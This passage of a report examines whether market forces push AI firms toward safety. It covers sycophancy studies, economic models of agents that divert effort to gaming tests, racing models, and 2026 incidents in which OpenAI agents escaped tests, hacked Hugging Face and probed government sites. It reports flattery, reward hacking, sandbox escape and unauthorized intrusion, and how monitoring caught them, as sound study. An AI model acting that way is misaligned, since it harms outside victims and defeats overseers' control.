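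The best-known estimate for AI is much larger and much less reliable. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports an average abnormal loss of 21% after AI incidents. That is more than twenty times the average for cyberattacks and close to the fall when a company first reveals that its accounts were false. The estimate comes from five American firms, so one bad month at a single firm could account for much of it. Banks also seem unlikely to lose a fifth of their value whenever their software makes a mistake. Other firms in the industry lost a more ordinary 0.13% over three days.

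### Which AI harms companies expect to pay for

Companies' warnings to investors are another way to see which harms end up costing them money. US law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Many defenders of this rule believe that harm to other people eventually costs a company money. If they are right, such harm should appear in these warnings.

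In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared 9,001 incidents in which AI had caused harm since 2016 with the risk warnings in 18,229 company filings. They identified the companies that had supplied or used the systems, and sorted the incidents and the warnings into the same 24 types of risk. Language models did most of the sorting and agreed closely with a human on samples. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had published filings both before and after the incident.

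In half of these incidents, the company never disclosed that type of risk, and disclosure varied widely by type of harm. The filings covered 67% of system failures, such as software that gives false information, breaks down in unfamiliar conditions or has security holes. They covered only 2% of what the researchers call social system harms, which include disinformation, surveillance and damage to the news media. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's owner, Alphabet, had already warned investors about that type of risk. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, and Alphabet's filings contained no matching warning.

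Companies that mention many risks will have warned of some incidents by luck. To test whether luck could explain the pattern, the researchers shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents a thousand times. In the shuffled data, 29% of social system harms had a prior warning, compared with 1% in the real data. The gap between system failures and social system harms also appeared within single companies. Meta, for example, had warned in advance about 61% of the system failures it was involved in and 4% of the social system harms.

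Disclosure has improved quickly for other harms. The share of incidents that companies missed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Before 2024 companies missed 85% of the cases in which AI demeaned social groups, but since then they have missed only 3%. For social system harms, the share barely changed, from 99% before 2024 to 96% since. People who suffer discrimination can complain, sue or stop using a product, but no particular person can claim compensation for a social system harm such as a weaker press.

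Fraud does not fit the division between failures and social harms. Criminals ran scam advertisements with faked videos on Facebook, for instance, and the victims were often Facebook users. But American law largely protects platforms from liability for what others post. Companies had disclosed the risk in only 58% of fraud cases, and Allmendinger and colleagues think companies start to mention fraud once they come under pressure.

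The study measures what companies disclose, not what incidents cost them. A company might lose money from a harm it never mentioned, or mention one that costs it nothing. A harm that would ruin a small company may be trivial to Amazon, which had warned of the relevant type of risk for only 8 of its 150 incidents. The study also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which had no listed shares during the period it covers, although OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

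Investors seem to react to some kinds of AI news. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) sorts 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles about AI risks by topic and examines whether shares that tend to move with news about a topic earn different returns. The results differed by type of risk, and one type was closely tied to news about AI policy and regulation. This is evidence about sentiment across the whole market, so it does not show how much a firm loses when its own model misbehaves.

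### Whether users left AI companies

Deployers do drop AI products that embarrass them. *RealHarm* (2025) collects published failures of language-model applications, and damage to reputation was the main harm to the deployer in almost 90% of them. About a fifth of those cases had severe consequences, and often the company took the system offline. For example, the delivery company DPD switched off part of its chatbot in January 2024 after a customer got it to swear and criticize DPD. Financial loss was the main harm in only two cases. The collection relies on public reports, so it contains failures that people found funny or shocking enough to publish and misses those that cost a company money in private.

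It is harder to tell whether customers leave AI developers. During the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026, the government moved most of its work away from Anthropic, but many consumers took Anthropic's side. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, hours after the government broke with Anthropic. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on February 28 as on February 27. Anthropic's Claude became the top free app in Apple's US store.

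Anthropic's sales also grew fast. In mid-February it put its annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) at $14 billion. By early April that figure was above $30 billion, and the number of business customers spending over $1 million a year had doubled to more than 1,000.

These figures are weak evidence about cause. Anthropic's revenue had already been growing about tenfold a year, and demand for AI coding agents was booming, so its sales would probably have risen sharply even without the dispute. Sensor Tower's figure covers a single day, and people who delete an app may keep their accounts or may never have paid. New customers might also have noticed the company because it was in the news, then chosen it for the quality of its product.

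Fast growth can also hide a serious loss of customers. Between those two dates, Anthropic's revenue grew by about 1.4% a day. If it had lost 5% of its revenue overnight, growth at that rate would have replaced it in less than four days, and nobody would have noticed the loss in the monthly totals.

The same difficulty applies to the misbehavior that developers disclosed later in 2026. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked into Hugging Face, the victim was another company and OpenAI's customers lost nothing, so the studies of fraud and pollution suggest that few of them would leave. OpenAI had no listed shares, so nobody can check this with an event study. Investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion two months after Huang and Klein had discussed the break-in, so they evidently did not expect businesses to give up on AI agents. Some may have expected Anthropic to gain from OpenAI's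 embarrassment.

A better test would compare customers directly affected by an incident with similar customers that were not. Developers have the records to do this but little reason to publish the results.

### Faults that customers like

In the cases so far, customers either disliked a fault or did not care about it, but sometimes they prefer it. One example is sycophancy, a model's habit of telling people what they want to hear. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested five leading AI assistants and found sycophancy in all of them. The assistants praised arguments more when users said they liked them, and often abandoned correct answers when questioned. The researchers also found that, in the human ratings developers use for training, people were more likely to prefer answers that matched their own views and sometimes chose a well-written flattering answer over a correct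 one.

In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford reported that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. The team then ran experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. Those who talked to a flattering version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

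When a chatbot harms the other person in a user's quarrel, that person is not its customer and cannot switch to a different one. The user may be harmed too, but doesn't see it that way. A company that watched only its ratings and returning users would conclude that it had improved the product.

In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it excessively flattering. Users posted examples in which it praised terrible business ideas and supported people who had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It later explained that giving new weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened another part of the training that kept flattery under control. Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the new version's manner was slightly off, but a trial had suggested that users liked it, and the company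 released it. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that people in the trial had also been more likely to come back to ChatGPT each day.

Public ridicule got the fault corrected very quickly, as optimists can fairly point out, but the ridicule was a response to extreme examples. A milder version of the fault would have scored well in the same trial without drawing much ridicule.

Some customers also protested when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025 with GPT-5, which it said was less sycophantic. Many users complained that GPT-5 was cold, and within days OpenAI gave paying customers GPT-4o back. The protest doesn't prove that they wanted flattery, because they may have missed GPT-4o's warmth, its writing style or simply what they were used to. They were also not typical. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in early 2026, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

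*Moloch's Bargain*, a 2025 paper by Batu El and James Zou of Stanford, examines what happens when developers train models to win customers. Some writers use "Moloch" as a name for competition that leaves everyone worse off. El and Zou had two small language models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Other language models, each playing a particular person, acted as the audience and chose between competing texts. The researchers then trained the two small models on the winning texts.

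The trained models became more persuasive and less honest, even though they were instructed to stay truthful. Sales rose by 6.3%, and deceptive claims in the pitches rose by 14%. Candidates' vote share rose by 4.9%, and disinformation rose by 22.3%. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%.

The experiment's simulated audience could not check claims or learn from a bad purchase. Real shoppers who order a leather bag and receive a plastic one can return it and warn others, so the experiment probably exaggerates how much an ordinary shop would gain by lying. The experiment is more realistic for elections and social media, where people may never find out that a message was false and much of the harm falls on those who did not believe it. There, a company that kept its model honest would lose votes or attention to a rival that did not, and its audience would not reward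 it for being honest.

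## What economic models say about competition and safety

Competition can make firms more careful, because customers can switch to a more reliable supplier, but it can also lead firms to skip tests so that they can launch before their rivals. Economists have built mathematical models to work out which effect is stronger. They reach different answers mainly because they make different assumptions about who bears the losses when an AI system goes wrong.

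### An agent with two goals

Pinter's November 2026 model deals with misalignment most directly. In the model, many small firms each own some AI capacity, which can be thought of as hours of computing. In each firm, an AI agent divides these hours between useful work and an unauthorized task, such as making software pass its tests without making it work. The owner then hires workers, who can't produce anything without the agent's useful work. Finally, a disaster may strike all the firms at once and destroy part of their output.

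The agent wants the firm to make a profit, but it also wants a high score on the unauthorized task. It chooses how many hours, b, to divert to that task so as to make

J = m·Π(A − b) + ψ·ln(1 + b/b0)

as large as possible. Here A is the firm's total capacity, Π(A − b) is the profit from the hours left for useful work, and m is the share of that profit the firm can expect to keep, given the chance of a disaster. The last term is the score. A larger ψ means that the agent cares more about it, and b0 sets how quickly extra hours stop adding to it.

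The chance of a disaster is

q = 1 − exp(−ξX)

where X is total diversion across all firms and ξ measures how dangerous diversion is. If a fraction ρ of income survives a disaster, then m = 1 − q + ρq. Each firm is too small to affect X, so neither its owner nor its agent takes account of the danger it adds.

Market prices limit how many hours agents divert from useful work, an effect Pinter calls price discipline. If agents everywhere divert more hours, firms have less useful AI work for their employees to build on, so they want fewer employees, and wages fall. Because useful AI work is now scarce and labor is cheap, an extra hour of useful work adds more to profit than before. An agent that cares about profit therefore has a reason to go back to useful work.

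The strength of this restraint can be calculated from his main numerical example. If all agents diverted half their hours, the profit from one more useful hour would rise by about 74%. It would rise by 59% even if wages stayed the same, because each firm would be short of useful AI work. Most of the restraint would therefore exist inside a single firm, and the labor market adds only a little.

The risk of a disaster, by contrast, encourages diversion. A disaster destroys the firm's profit, but the agent keeps its score, just as a coding agent keeps the credit for a test it passed last week. If more diversion makes a disaster more likely, it reduces the expected reward for useful work but not the reward for gaming the tests. Diversion by some agents therefore makes diversion more attractive to the rest.

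### Three outcomes for the same economy

Because each agent's best choice depends on what the others do, the same economy can end up in different states. An equilibrium is a level of diversion that agents will choose if they expect the others to choose it. Pinter gives an example with three equilibria, in which diversion is very dangerous (ξ = 5) and a disaster destroys 99% of output. The table also shows the chance of a disaster and the output at each equilibrium, calculated from his equations.

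| Capacity diverted | Chance of a disaster | Output before any disaster, compared with no diversion |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 99% |
| 35% | 83% | 92% |
| 87% | 99% | 67% |

When agents divert 3%, they expect their firms to keep 86% of profits, so useful work is still rewarding. When they divert 87%, they expect their firms to keep about 2%, so the score is almost their only reason to work. The economy is unlikely to stay at 35%. If agents expect slightly more diversion, they divert more still, until they reach 87%, and if they expect slightly less, they fall back to 3%. Bank runs work similarly, with depositors rushing to withdraw because they expect others to.

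A small change in the agents' goals can also remove the good outcome. As ψ rises by 18%, diversion rises gradually from 3% to about 15% and then jumps to about 90%, because no equilibrium remains in between. A firm that tracked diversion would see a modest problem and then a disaster, which gives reason to doubt that small failures will teach firms how to avoid large ones. More reassuringly, agents divert nothing if ψ falls by a little over a quarter, so an agent in the model can have a misaligned goal and never act on it.

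### Too much AI, and perhaps too much checking

Pinter also finds that owners buy too much capacity, because each ignores three effects on everyone else. When all firms expand, competition for workers raises wages, which makes useful AI work less profitable and leads agents to divert more. Agents also divert part of the new capacity, so firms expect to keep less of their profit, which further weakens the agents' incentive to do useful work. Finally, the greater chance of a disaster lowers everyone's expected income, regardless of how the agents respond. In his example, firms install about 16% more capacity than would be best.

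This holds with one industry, but Pinter shows that it can reverse with two. Suppose one industry makes software and another makes the devices that run it. If device makers install more AI, devices become plentiful and software becomes relatively scarce, so the price of software rises and the agents in software firms return to useful work. In one example, agents divert 61% of capacity in one industry and 0.25% in the other, and expanding the second industry reduces total diversion. A charge on AI capacity in the second industry would therefore do harm, while a charge on the first, or the same charge on both, would help.

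Owners can also pay to check their agents' work, for example with hidden tests that make faked results less rewarding. When all firms check more, they produce more and bid up wages, so each owner gains less than expected. If disasters were impossible, having every firm check slightly less would make people better off, even though part of the benefit of checking goes to others. When disasters are possible, checking has an extra benefit that owners ignore, which may or may not outweigh the effect on wages.

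The result is clearer if firms keep their total spending the same and move some of it from buying AI to checking it. A small shift makes people better off, as long as diversion adds to the risk of disaster and the economy is in a stable state. In Pinter's example, firms already spend about 27% of their AI budget on checking. This cuts the agents' interest in the score by more than half, yet the agents still divert 37% of capacity. So in this model, a rule that only required more checking might not help, but moving money from capacity to checking would.

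### Twelve guesses about the numbers

Nobody has measured how much capacity AI agents divert across an economy, so Pinter asked language models to estimate it. Four models, one each from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each assessed three times a hypothetical group of 10,000 software firms that all use the same coding agent for a year. A disaster was defined as a loss of at least 5% of the economy's output. In effect, the models estimated how much capacity the agents would divert if disasters were impossible, how likely a disaster would be if they diverted 10%, and how much income would remain after one.

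When Pinter put each set of central estimates into his equations, agents diverted between 1.0% and 6.6% of capacity, and the chance of a disaster during the year was between 0.1% and 1.3%. Each set of estimates gave only one equilibrium, so the economy could not move to a bad one. Fear of a disaster added at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion.

The low diversion in these results was largely an input, so they are less reassuring than they look. The language models had guessed that agents would divert 1% to 6.5% without any risk of disaster, and the equations barely changed those figures. The respondents also supplied 36 alternative scenarios, and the chance of disaster was 68% in one and 83% in another. Pinter also built a case with three equilibria using figures within one respondent's ranges.

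With the central estimates, the average loss is between 0.01% and 0.24% of a year's income. In the worst scenario, there is an 83% chance of a disaster that destroys 70% of income, so the average loss is 58%. A firm or a government would act very differently depending on which figure it believed.

Adding more guesses of this kind would not settle the matter. The four language models were trained on much of the same text, so their twelve answers are not independent evidence. The answers also used different definitions of diversion. Some covered only agents that game tests inside their own firm, while others included agents that interfere with systems many firms share, which is much more dangerous. The questions also held the agents' abilities fixed for a year, though those abilities were improving quickly. Pinter calls the exercise exploratory and suggests estimating the economic model from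 data on what agents do.

### What the agent has to care about

Price discipline works only if the agent cares about profit. An agent that cared only about its score would divert everything, whatever happened to wages. Pinter suggests that an agent might care about revenue because revenue pays for its computing. But the coding agents in the reward-hacking experiments learned from test results, and nobody told them what the software was worth to a customer, so a higher price for good software would give them no reason to write it.

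The owner could pass the signal on by checking the agent's work more closely or replacing the agent, and would replace one that did no useful work. But this works only if the owner notices the fault, and Wentworth worries about hidden faults that owners miss. Even an agent that cares about profit needs to know enough about prices and labor costs to see that useful work has become more valuable, and Pinter assumes that the agent knows this much.

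He also assumes that a disaster doesn't reduce the agent's score, but he relaxes this in an appendix. If a disaster reduces profit and score by the same proportion, it no longer favors score over profit, and the bad equilibria disappear. In the example with three outcomes, agents would then divert about 1.4% of capacity, and the chance of a disaster would fall from 14% to about 7%. Some risk would remain because agents would still ignore the danger to everyone else.

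A disaster's effect on the agents' score depends on the kind of disaster. If agents bring down the computers they run on, they probably can't add to their score anymore. If humans lose control of the agents, the score may rise, since nobody can stop the agents from pursuing it. Pinter's appendix doesn't cover a score that rises in a disaster, but putting one into his equations makes the feedback stronger than in his main example. So the model is least reassuring about loss of control, which is the outcome that matters most.

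Finally, his agents act independently, while in practice one supplier's system might direct the agents in many firms. Such a system would take into account that diversion lowers wages across its clients, which makes diversion cheaper, and that it endangers all of them, which is a reason to divert less. In the example with three outcomes, the danger is so great that the second effect easily outweighs the first near the 3% equilibrium. With the language models' central estimates, the first effect is larger, so handing more firms to one system would increase diversion.

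### Deployers that pay for accidents

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, considers more ordinary failures and is more optimistic about competition. In this economic model, one developer sells a language model to several competing deployers, for example travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Each agency loses reputation or pays penalties when this happens. The developer and the agencies can both pay for more safety training data, which reduces accidents.

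The developer chooses how much to invest and then negotiates a fee with each agency separately. The agencies then decide how much further training to do before competing for customers. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. Because the agency gains from taking those customers but the industry as a whole doesn't, competition makes each agency invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit.

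The size of the effect depends on the model's assumptions. Suppose five agencies offer moderately similar services (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), and doubling the safety data halves the avoidable accidents. The formulas then imply that each agency ends up with about 53% more safety data than would be best for the industry's profit. If customers' gains from better and cheaper services also count, each agency has about 3% less than would be best. The 3% figure leaves out any direct harm accidents do to customers.

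More competitors don't always mean more safety, however. Rivalry leads agencies to do more for safety than would be best for their industry as a whole, but with five agencies instead of two, each has fewer sales and so saves less money by preventing accidents. In the same example, each of the five has about 17% less safety data than each of the two would.

The developer's safety training helps every agency, but the developer gets only part of the benefit back through fees. Suppose it captures half the gain in each negotiation, charges by subscription, and has to collect four times as much data to double the data's value to an agency. If the agencies also do some training of their own, the developer collects only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. The agencies would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but separate negotiations don't produce such a deal. A subsidy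 for the developer could help, and minimum safety standards never reduce total investment in this model. But very strict standards could persuade agencies not to use AI, or drive the developer out of the market.

Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. The model assumes that accidents cost the deployer money, which is plausible for bad legal advice but not for harm to third parties. It includes the money spent on safety training but omits the rest of the alignment tax, such as a less useful AI or a delayed release. It also has only one developer, so it can't show what happens when developers race one another.

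### Races to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

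Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows who is ahead. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Taking the win from a rival whose AI would work with probability s is worth s·e, so the team gains ε·s·e/μ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now slightly more likely to fail, which costs it ε/n. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain no longer exceeds the cost. This happens at

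s = μ/(e·n)

so the chance of a disaster is 1 − μ/(e·n), or zero if that is negative.

In this model, μ measures how much skill matters relative to cutting corners in deciding who wins, and e measures how much each team dislikes losing to a rival. When both equal 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If e falls to 0.5, two teams take every precaution and the risk disappears, but five teams still have a 60% chance of disaster. A higher μ makes the race safer because a team gains less by cutting corners.

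A firm that cares only about profit can have an enmity, e, close to 1 without disliking its rivals. If a rival's victory would leave the firm with no business, its owners lose as much as they would if a disaster ruined it, because their loss is capped in both cases. They will therefore take large risks to avoid coming second. If firms can earn good profits in second place, e is much lower and the model predicts much less danger.

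Knowing more about rivals makes the race more dangerous. If every team can see the others' capabilities, the leader can be careful only in proportion to its lead. With two teams and the values above, the average lead is a third, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%.

In the model, safety also never makes the AI more attractive to customers, which excludes profitable safety work like OpenAI's on its chatbots. There is only one prize and one launch, so firms can't learn from small failures. The model therefore describes a contest for a decisive lead better than the everyday sale of chatbots.

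### Why drug companies don't race this way

Drug companies also benefit from being early, yet they do not usually compete by skipping safety tests. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, think this is mainly because regulators, courts and customers already penalize drug companies for unsafe products. These penalties set a minimum level of safety that competition can't push companies below. All three worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper. They thought that AI companies faced the same three pressures but that each was weaker.

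Customers often can't tell how safe an AI system is, and if they wait to see which systems cause accidents, the harm may be irreversible. The developer may not know either, since even experts struggle to predict how a neural network will fail. An overconfident company will do too little about safety even if it would bear all the losses from an accident.

Regulators need a detailed understanding of the technology to write good rules, and a company that dislikes the rules can often move to another country. Courts act after harm has occurred. Askell and colleagues consider a company that suddenly leaps many years ahead of its competitors. It might use its lead to undermine them or seize resources. Customers' opinions would then hardly matter to it, and a court might be unable to enforce a judgment against it.

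When customers, courts and regulators put little pressure on companies to be safe, racing reduces safety further. A company certain of being first would take as much care as those pressures reward. A company in a close race takes less, because it could lose the lead by spending time on safety. Each company's cuts give the others a reason to cut too, and all of them can end up with more dangerous systems and the same positions in the race. OpenAI made the same point when it called for industry cooperation, which it said would mean taking proper precautions while still competing.

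The argument depends on an advantage to being first, which Askell and colleagues admit may not exist. Companies that enter a market later can copy the leader's research and learn what customers and regulators want, and some studies find that late entrants usually do better. A leader that is far ahead also has less reason to give up safety for speed. The danger is greatest when several companies are close competitors and customers are likely to stay with whichever enters the market first.

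### Whether a disaster hits one firm or all of them

A simple example shows why the models reach different conclusions. Suppose two labs each have a new system that would bring in $100 billion. Launching now carries a 20% chance of a disaster that destroys the lab's business, but a year of testing would remove that risk. If only one lab launches now, it takes $10 billion of business from the other.

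If a disaster ruins only the lab that causes it, each lab does better by waiting, so commercial self-interest is enough to make both wait. If the rival launches now, launching is worth $80 billion on average and waiting is worth at least $90 billion. If the rival waits, launching is worth $88 billion and waiting is worth $100 billion.

Now suppose a disaster ruins both labs, and the first launch creates the danger, whichever lab makes it. If the rival launches, a lab that waits still faces the 20% risk and also loses customers, so waiting is worth $72 billion, compared with $80 billion for launching. If the rival waits, it is still better to wait. Both labs would prefer that they both wait, but each does better to launch if it expects the other to launch.

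A worse potential disaster doesn't give a lab more reason to wait if it expects its rival to launch. Suppose the owners fear for their lives and count a disaster as a loss of $1 trillion. If the rival launches, that loss is equally likely whether they launch or wait, so launching is still better by $8 billion. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model of the race to general AI, where players launch early as if there were no risk, however large the catastrophe. This is a serious problem for Barnett's argument that developers will be careful because they would die too.

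Competition encourages care when the careless firm bears the loss and its rivals gain from its mistake, but discourages care when speed wins customers and a disaster would hit every firm, whichever one caused it. Tsoy's travel agencies are in the first situation. Firms in the race that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman describe are in the second because every team gets zero after a disaster, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which unsafe developers move faster but only they bear the risk. That assumption fits a faulty product better than an AI that escapes human control.

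Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study the second situation in *Racing to Ruin*. Two firms advance a technology, and each decides when to stop. The risk of a disaster grows as the technology advances and ends once both firms have stopped. A disaster ends both firms' profits. In one of their examples, the market a firm can sell to grows by about 35% a year as its technology improves, while the yearly risk of a disaster starts at about 20% and grows by about 50% a year. If the firms always split the market equally, they stop after about a year, and the chance of a disaster by then is 22%.

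The outcome is much worse if better technology also wins customers. If a firm that is a year ahead gets 73% of the market, the firms may continue for about three and a half years, until the yearly danger has quadrupled, with a 78% chance of a disaster along the way. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, but they show how much rivalry can add to a risk that firms would partly accept without it.

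In this model the race stops there because each firm can see what the other does. A firm that stops knows its rival will notice and have no reason to continue. If news travels too slowly, the firms might never stop, which would make disaster certain. The same can happen if each firm suspects the other will continue regardless. When trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis both said in January 2026 that they would favor a pause if all their competitors paused too, but Amodei doubted that anyone could enforce one.

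Better information about rivals does not always make firms safer. If trust is moderate, faster news about each other can lead each firm to wait for the other to stop, so neither stops early. Stopping at once becomes worthwhile again only when news is fast enough. Armstrong and his coauthors found that teams take more risks when they can see how capable their rivals are. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms can stop safely only if they can see when a rival has stopped. An outside inspector would therefore do more good by confirming that a lab had stopped than by publishing how advanced its systems were.

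## What AI companies did when their models misbehaved, 2025–2026

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar break-ins within weeks. These incidents are a useful test of commercial self-interest because they mostly hurt outsiders, so a company that acted only when customers complained would have done little. OpenAI paused part of its training twice, and Anthropic moved engineers from products to safety work. But both companies also argued that slowing down unilaterally is costly or even counterproductive.

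### Eight weeks of warnings

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking tests of how well they could break into computer systems. OpenAI uses these tests to decide what safeguards a model needs. Many of the agents got stuck and went looking for the answers elsewhere. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also broke into part of OpenAI's own network and could read 956 stored secrets, such as login credentials.

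OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, in August 2026. Together with Axios' reporting, it shows how long the trouble had been visible.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw agents using the internet and exchanging messages without permission | The people who handled the July 5 problem did not know how serious this was |
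| June 27 | A security tool raised an alarm about the agents | Staff on call let the tests continue |
| July 5 | Agents had overloaded an internal service | Security staff repaired it and restarted the tests |
| July 10–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing, because it had not noticed |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced the attack | It did not yet know its own agents were responsible |
| July 19–21 | Another alarm went off | It stopped the tests, traced the attack to its agents, and told Hugging Face and the public |

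At OpenAI, small failures came before large ones, but staff saw them as separate problems. Optimists expect firms to learn from small failures before large ones arrive, yet OpenAI concedes that some of the early signs should have led it to act sooner.

OpenAI ran the tests without the instructions and automatic checks it already used with the models it sells. When it later ran the tests with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, the models' tendency to break into other systems fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also monitored models' written reasoning in many of its training runs, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

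The version customers used was far safer than the version that could hurt only OpenAI and outsiders. Critics who think firms fix only the failures their customers see would expect this. The difference also had an innocent reason, since the tests were meant to measure what the models could do without restraint.

OpenAI's training had made the problem worse. In one training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack, agents increasingly searched for hidden answers, and the training sometimes rewarded them for it. They also rarely gave up. Of the 898 test problems, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the problems that the agents discussed with one another.

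Business customers also dislike agents that cheat or never admit that a task is impossible, and OpenAI says it is now expanding its training against both faults. If it had fixed them earlier to please customers, it might have prevented an attack on a company that was not involved in the tests.

### The first pause

OpenAI announced its response on August 18, 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested smaller ones.

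OpenAI said it paused because of the attack on Hugging Face and because Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the attack, might be able to carry out very dangerous cyberattacks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a safety policy first published in 2023, required it to slow down in that case until it had suitable safeguards. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company told journalists the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although it had listed the attack among its reasons for the pause.

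OpenAI says the work brought "great cost and delays" but gives no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is tiny for a company of OpenAI's size. The continuing cost of monitoring matters more, and OpenAI puts it at about 20% of the computing power that the monitored work uses. A rival that skipped the monitoring could do 20% more of that work for the same money. This is one of the few cases where a developer has put a figure on part of its alignment tax.

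OpenAI said on August 7 that it was slowing Astra down, and it had released the model by September 11. By then customers were using Astra so heavily that the company had temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan (Siddiqui 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). If the delay lost OpenAI customers, the loss was not obvious. A company short of computing power may also give up less by pausing training, because it can use some of the machines to serve customers.

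No authority ordered the delay. A White House official said OpenAI had told the government about it voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). But politicians were already pressing AI companies to act. On July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the attack, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the government order a developer to shut down its most powerful models.

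The bill was a weaker threat to OpenAI than its timing suggests. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the bill's draft was dated July 13, before anyone outside knew about the attack. The bill would require developers to report serious incidents only if they happened outside structured testing, so it might not have covered this one. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in late August, after the pause.

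Employees may have had more influence. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). The company had recently lost its head of ethics and its head of safety systems. If Freedman is right, the pause served OpenAI's commercial interest even though no customer had asked for it, because experienced researchers are hard to replace. Employees who care about outsiders can punish a company for harming them, which customers rarely do, but they have this influence only while the company employs and needs them.

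### The second pause

On September 20, an agent in an OpenAI training run got onto the live internet and used a public chatbot, although it was supposed to work only with a stored copy of the web. *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (吴, 2026) reports that a monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that human reviewers stepped in three minutes later. They ended the run after two and a half hours.

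This response was much faster than the one in the summer, when OpenAI took almost eight weeks to stop the tests after the first sign of trouble. It was still slower than the company's new standard for its most serious alerts, which required staff to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI considered this incident less severe than the earlier ones, so it may not have applied that standard.

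OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models but kept its public products running. Its safety argument for the run had relied on the model being unable to reach the live internet (IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026)). OpenAI decided never to restart the affected run, even though the model's training already penalized this kind of escape, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

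Outsiders also had a part in this. OpenAI announced the training pause on September 25, hours after disclosing that its agents had done things nobody asked for on US government websites during the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes one case in which agents found public information on the Securities and Exchange Commission's website and posted it elsewhere. The AI evaluator Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

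Nobody forced OpenAI to stop training. President Trump told reporters that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The company could have treated the September incident as minor, fixed the gap and continued training.

The pause ended on October 1. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three days earlier, proposes requiring developers to write structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. OpenAI's long-term goal is for these to become safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments that aviation and nuclear power companies use.

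OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, set out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. The company now trains its models without an internet connection, and it can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop (日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026)). These measures directly address what went wrong in July and September. They are good evidence that OpenAI corrects faults after incidents, but weaker evidence that it will find new kinds of faults before they cause damage.

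### Break-ins the victims had not noticed

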